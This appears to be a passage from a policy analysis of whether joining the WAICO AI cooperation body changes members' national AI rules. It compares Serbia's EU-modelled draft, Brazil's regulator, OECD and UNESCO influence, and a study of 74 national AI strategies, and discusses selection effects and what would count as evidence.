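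A rule from Brazil's telecommunications regulator is a better candidate for foreign influence, though from a different body, the OECD. In April 2025 the regulator required operators to follow eight principles when they use AI, including fairness, transparency and explainability, sustainability, and respect for fundamental rights and democratic values. Several of these closely match the OECD AI Principles, which Brazil endorsed in 2019. If the OECD principles were the source, the regulator turned a voluntary standard into a binding one. But UNESCO's 2021 recommendation contains much the same vocabulary, and only the drafters' records could show which text they used.

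### Serbia: influence from a union it has not joined

Serbia signed the Shanghai agreement before writing its AI law, so any law it passes will meet the timing test for WAICO. However, the law will be a poor example of WAICO's influence, because its content and the mechanism behind it both suggest that the EU shaped it.

The EU influences Serbia's AI rules through money and the prospect of membership. Serbia is a candidate for the EU, and the European Commission recommended in 2025 that it bring its laws into line with the AI Act, among other EU rules, according to EUpravo zato, a Serbian news site on European affairs. Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* reported in October 2026 that Serbia must adopt an AI law by the end of the year to draw the money set aside for it in the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans.

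According to NALED, a business association in the drafting group, the draft sorts AI systems into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal-risk. The EU uses the same categories. The draft also provides for an AI agency, a register of high-risk systems and a sandbox.

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of the civil society group Partners Serbia told *Vreme* that the text was almost copied from the EU act. Her best example is the exemption for defence. She argues that it makes sense in the EU act because member states regulate defence themselves, but that a country outside the EU has no such division of powers and ends up with no rules on military AI. A clause that does not fit its new setting is usually good evidence of copying, though a government might want a defence exemption anyway.

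She considers what the drafters left out more important. The government would appoint the AI agency's director and approve its budget, so the agency would not be independent. The draft also omits the roles that the EU act gives to civil society and academics. A separate amendment would limit people's data protection rights when organisations process their data for AI. There is no evidence that these choices come from Chinese ideas about state control, though critics of WAICO might see them that way. A government that dislikes independent regulators could decide not to create one without following a foreign model.

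In early October Serbia had only a working version, not yet an official draft, and elections were approaching. Serbia has a poor record with such deadlines. *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, found that Serbia had achieved one of seven digital reform steps, with one more approved earlier by the Commission. Bills at an advanced stage repeatedly failed to reach parliament in time. Even a large payment tied to a deadline does not guarantee a law, and WAICO offers its members no such payments or deadlines.

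Serbia also offers the clearest evidence of an open body's influence in any of the four countries. The government's AI guidelines incorporate the principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, as Morrison Foerster notes, and prepare the way for a law aligned with the EU act. The guidelines are not binding, but they name the UNESCO text as their source, which removes most of the guesswork about its influence. UNESCO had this effect without inspections or penalties, by publishing principles detailed enough for a government to borrow.

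### What studies of older bodies have measured

The OECD has had much longer than WAICO to influence its members. Forty-two countries signed up to its AI Principles in May 2019. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises work by Jessica Newman, who expected each country to put the principles into practice differently, depending on its culture, economy and infrastructure.

*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), an early attempt to measure the results, collected 100 documents and websites with AI principles from 29 countries. It also found 121 attempts to put the principles to use, such as guidelines, standards or software tools, but these came from only 14 countries. This suggests that publishing principles is much easier than applying them, although the collection came from online searches and probably missed material in less common languages.

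*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published a strategy. They kept the 74 strategies they could obtain in English, some of which were updated versions from the same country. They read each one for specific goals, methods and principles, and recorded whether each was present.

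| Idea | Strategies that contain it (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Nearly every strategy now promises ethical AI, as the second row shows, and this could be a sign of the OECD's influence. But the OECD principles also call for respect for human rights, and fewer than a third of the strategies make human rights a goal. Governments seem to have adopted the part of the shared vocabulary that commits them to the least. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, or focus on legislation and regulation.

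The study does not test whether membership made a difference, because it does not compare countries that endorsed the OECD principles with countries that did not. Support for AI research would probably be almost universal even without the OECD. A count by year also does not follow the same countries over time, so if an idea appears more often, governments may have changed their minds, or different governments may simply have published that year.

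The regional results are more relevant to membership. Faveri and Bhasin compared national strategies with those of the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic region. They found the closest match in Africa, where only two national goals were missing from the continental strategy. EU countries agreed with the EU on economic goals, skills and regulation but gave less weight to diversity and inclusion. Nordic and Baltic governments shared broad ethical values with their regional strategy but differed on much of the rest.

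This result is odd if similarity measures influence, because the EU can pass laws that bind its members and take them to court, whereas the African Union cannot enforce its AI strategy. Timing may explain part of it. The African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, when Mauritius, Egypt and several other members already had their own, so the continental text may reflect the national ones. African governments also share many needs, such as training and better infrastructure, that would lead them to similar goals even without a regional body.

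A convincing study of membership would instead have to record each country's rules before it joined, follow them for several years afterwards, and compare the changes with those in similar countries that stayed out.

### Why the states that join are different from the start

Even that comparison could mislead, because states choose which international bodies to join, a problem social scientists call selection. A government that already plans to regulate AI has little to lose by joining a body that recommends regulation. When that government then passes its law, membership appears to have caused a change that was already planned.

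The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe treaty is a simple case, because the EU had adopted its AI Act two years earlier.

Political scientists have argued over the same problem in the International Monetary Fund, using decades of data. Members can accept a rule against restricting payments for trade and other routine business with foreigners. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose such restrictions than others. In 2005 Jana von Stein replied that the countries that accepted it already differed from the rest in ways the data did not record. After adjusting for this, she found that the commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then tried another statistical method and still found an effect. Specialists have disagreed about this rule even though it is precise and has a long record, so a quick answer about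 a loose rule on AI is unlikely.

WAICO's signatories did not have to support any kind of AI regulation, and many seem to have joined for access to technology. If WAICO members have lighter AI rules than other countries in 2030, this may only be because the governments that signed were already more interested in adopting AI than in restraining it, not because membership changed their rules.

Researchers could reduce the selection problem in two ways. They could compare a member with a similar country outside the organisation, such as Kazakhstan with Mongolia. They could also use the dates of ratification, because a parliament may take one year or three to approve the agreement for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as elections or a crowded calendar. If members' rules change soon after they ratify, whether that is early or late, selection becomes a less likely explanation. WAICO's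 slow start makes this second comparison possible, provided enough signatories ratify.

### Influence that would not appear in a law

Little-known officials decide much of the detail in AI regulation, in rules below the level of a statute. Kazakhstan's law requires owners to keep documentation on their AI systems, but the AI ministry decides which documents they must keep and sets the criteria for what counts as an AI system. If the officials who write these lists had trained in Shanghai, they might bring back a Chinese checklist and apply it without any change to the law.

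Technical standards work in a similar way. A law may require a medical AI system to be reliable, and a standard then sets how many cases to test it on and what error rate is acceptable. Government buyers can make the standard compulsory without legislation by requiring it in a tender. Suppose six WAICO members agreed on a common test for medical software and their health ministries bought only products that had passed it. Every supplier to those ministries would have to pass the test, including suppliers from countries that had never joined, but a researcher who looked only at legislation would not see the change.

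Veronika Blablová argues in the CEIAS collection that the choice of a model matters too. Vietnam could end up with EU-style legislation and schools that use a Chinese model whose developer decided which questions it refuses. But a government can use such a model without joining WAICO, so this alone would not show that membership had an effect.

The same caution applies to training. WAICO has no Council yet to approve a programme, and the courses that Xi announced are China's own. If a Kenyan official attends one this year, any effect, good or bad, should be attributed to China. It could be attributed to WAICO only if the organisation began to run the courses, or if members got places that non-members could not.

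Some of this influence will be easier to see in future. Kazakhstan's law provides for public lists of trusted high-risk systems for each sector, and Serbia's draft includes a register. Researchers could use these lists to count how many public services depend on Chinese, American or European technology, and see whether the numbers change after a country ratifies the agreement. To make this possible, the lists would have to name the developer of the model behind each system, not only the local company that sold the service.

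### Is it too early to judge?

Defenders of WAICO can fairly say that it is too early to expect results. Its first members signed less than five months ago, the agreement is not in force, and laws take years. Brazil's bill, for example, dates from 2023 and is still unfinished. Countries could copy the UNESCO and OECD principles only after they were published, and WAICO has had no chance to publish anything comparable. The lack of any visible effect so far is very weak evidence that there will never be one.

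Supporters could make this argument indefinitely, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. An explicit citation would be the simplest. If a Kazakh decree or a Vietnamese standard cited a WAICO document by name, that would show WAICO had influenced its content, as Serbia's guidelines do for UNESCO. Shared wording would be nearly as strong evidence. If rules in Laos, Zambia and Belarus defined a "public service model" in the same unusual words, and no earlier text contained them, the most likely source would be a common draft.

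Brazil offers an unusually clear test of whether membership changes national rules. The Senate's text was fixed before the WAICO project began, and the Chamber will finish its version after Brazil's signing. Comparing the two versions would show any new provisions on sovereignty, open models or cooperation with developing countries. Such provisions would not be enough to show that membership caused the change, because Brazilian politicians were talking about digital sovereignty long before WAICO. A researcher would still have to find out who proposed the change and why.

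Early signs that WAICO could influence its members' rules would include a budget for legal assistance, a list of officials the Secretariat has trained, and a tender that requires compliance with a WAICO standard. None of these would prove that a rule had changed, but without them it is hard to see how the organisation could change one. It is too early to say that membership has had little effect on members' laws. That conclusion will be reasonable if the Council has met for two or three years, issued guidance and paid for training, and members' new rules still follow the EU's.

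The strongest evidence that membership changes national rules would be a member repealing a rule it already enforces. A government that writes a new rule may have wanted it anyway, but one that repeals an existing rule usually has a new reason to do so. Kazakhstan and Vietnam now both have AI laws in force. If either dropped a ban or a labelling duty soon after the Council advised its members to do so, selection could hardly explain the change, because the government had wanted the opposite when it joined.
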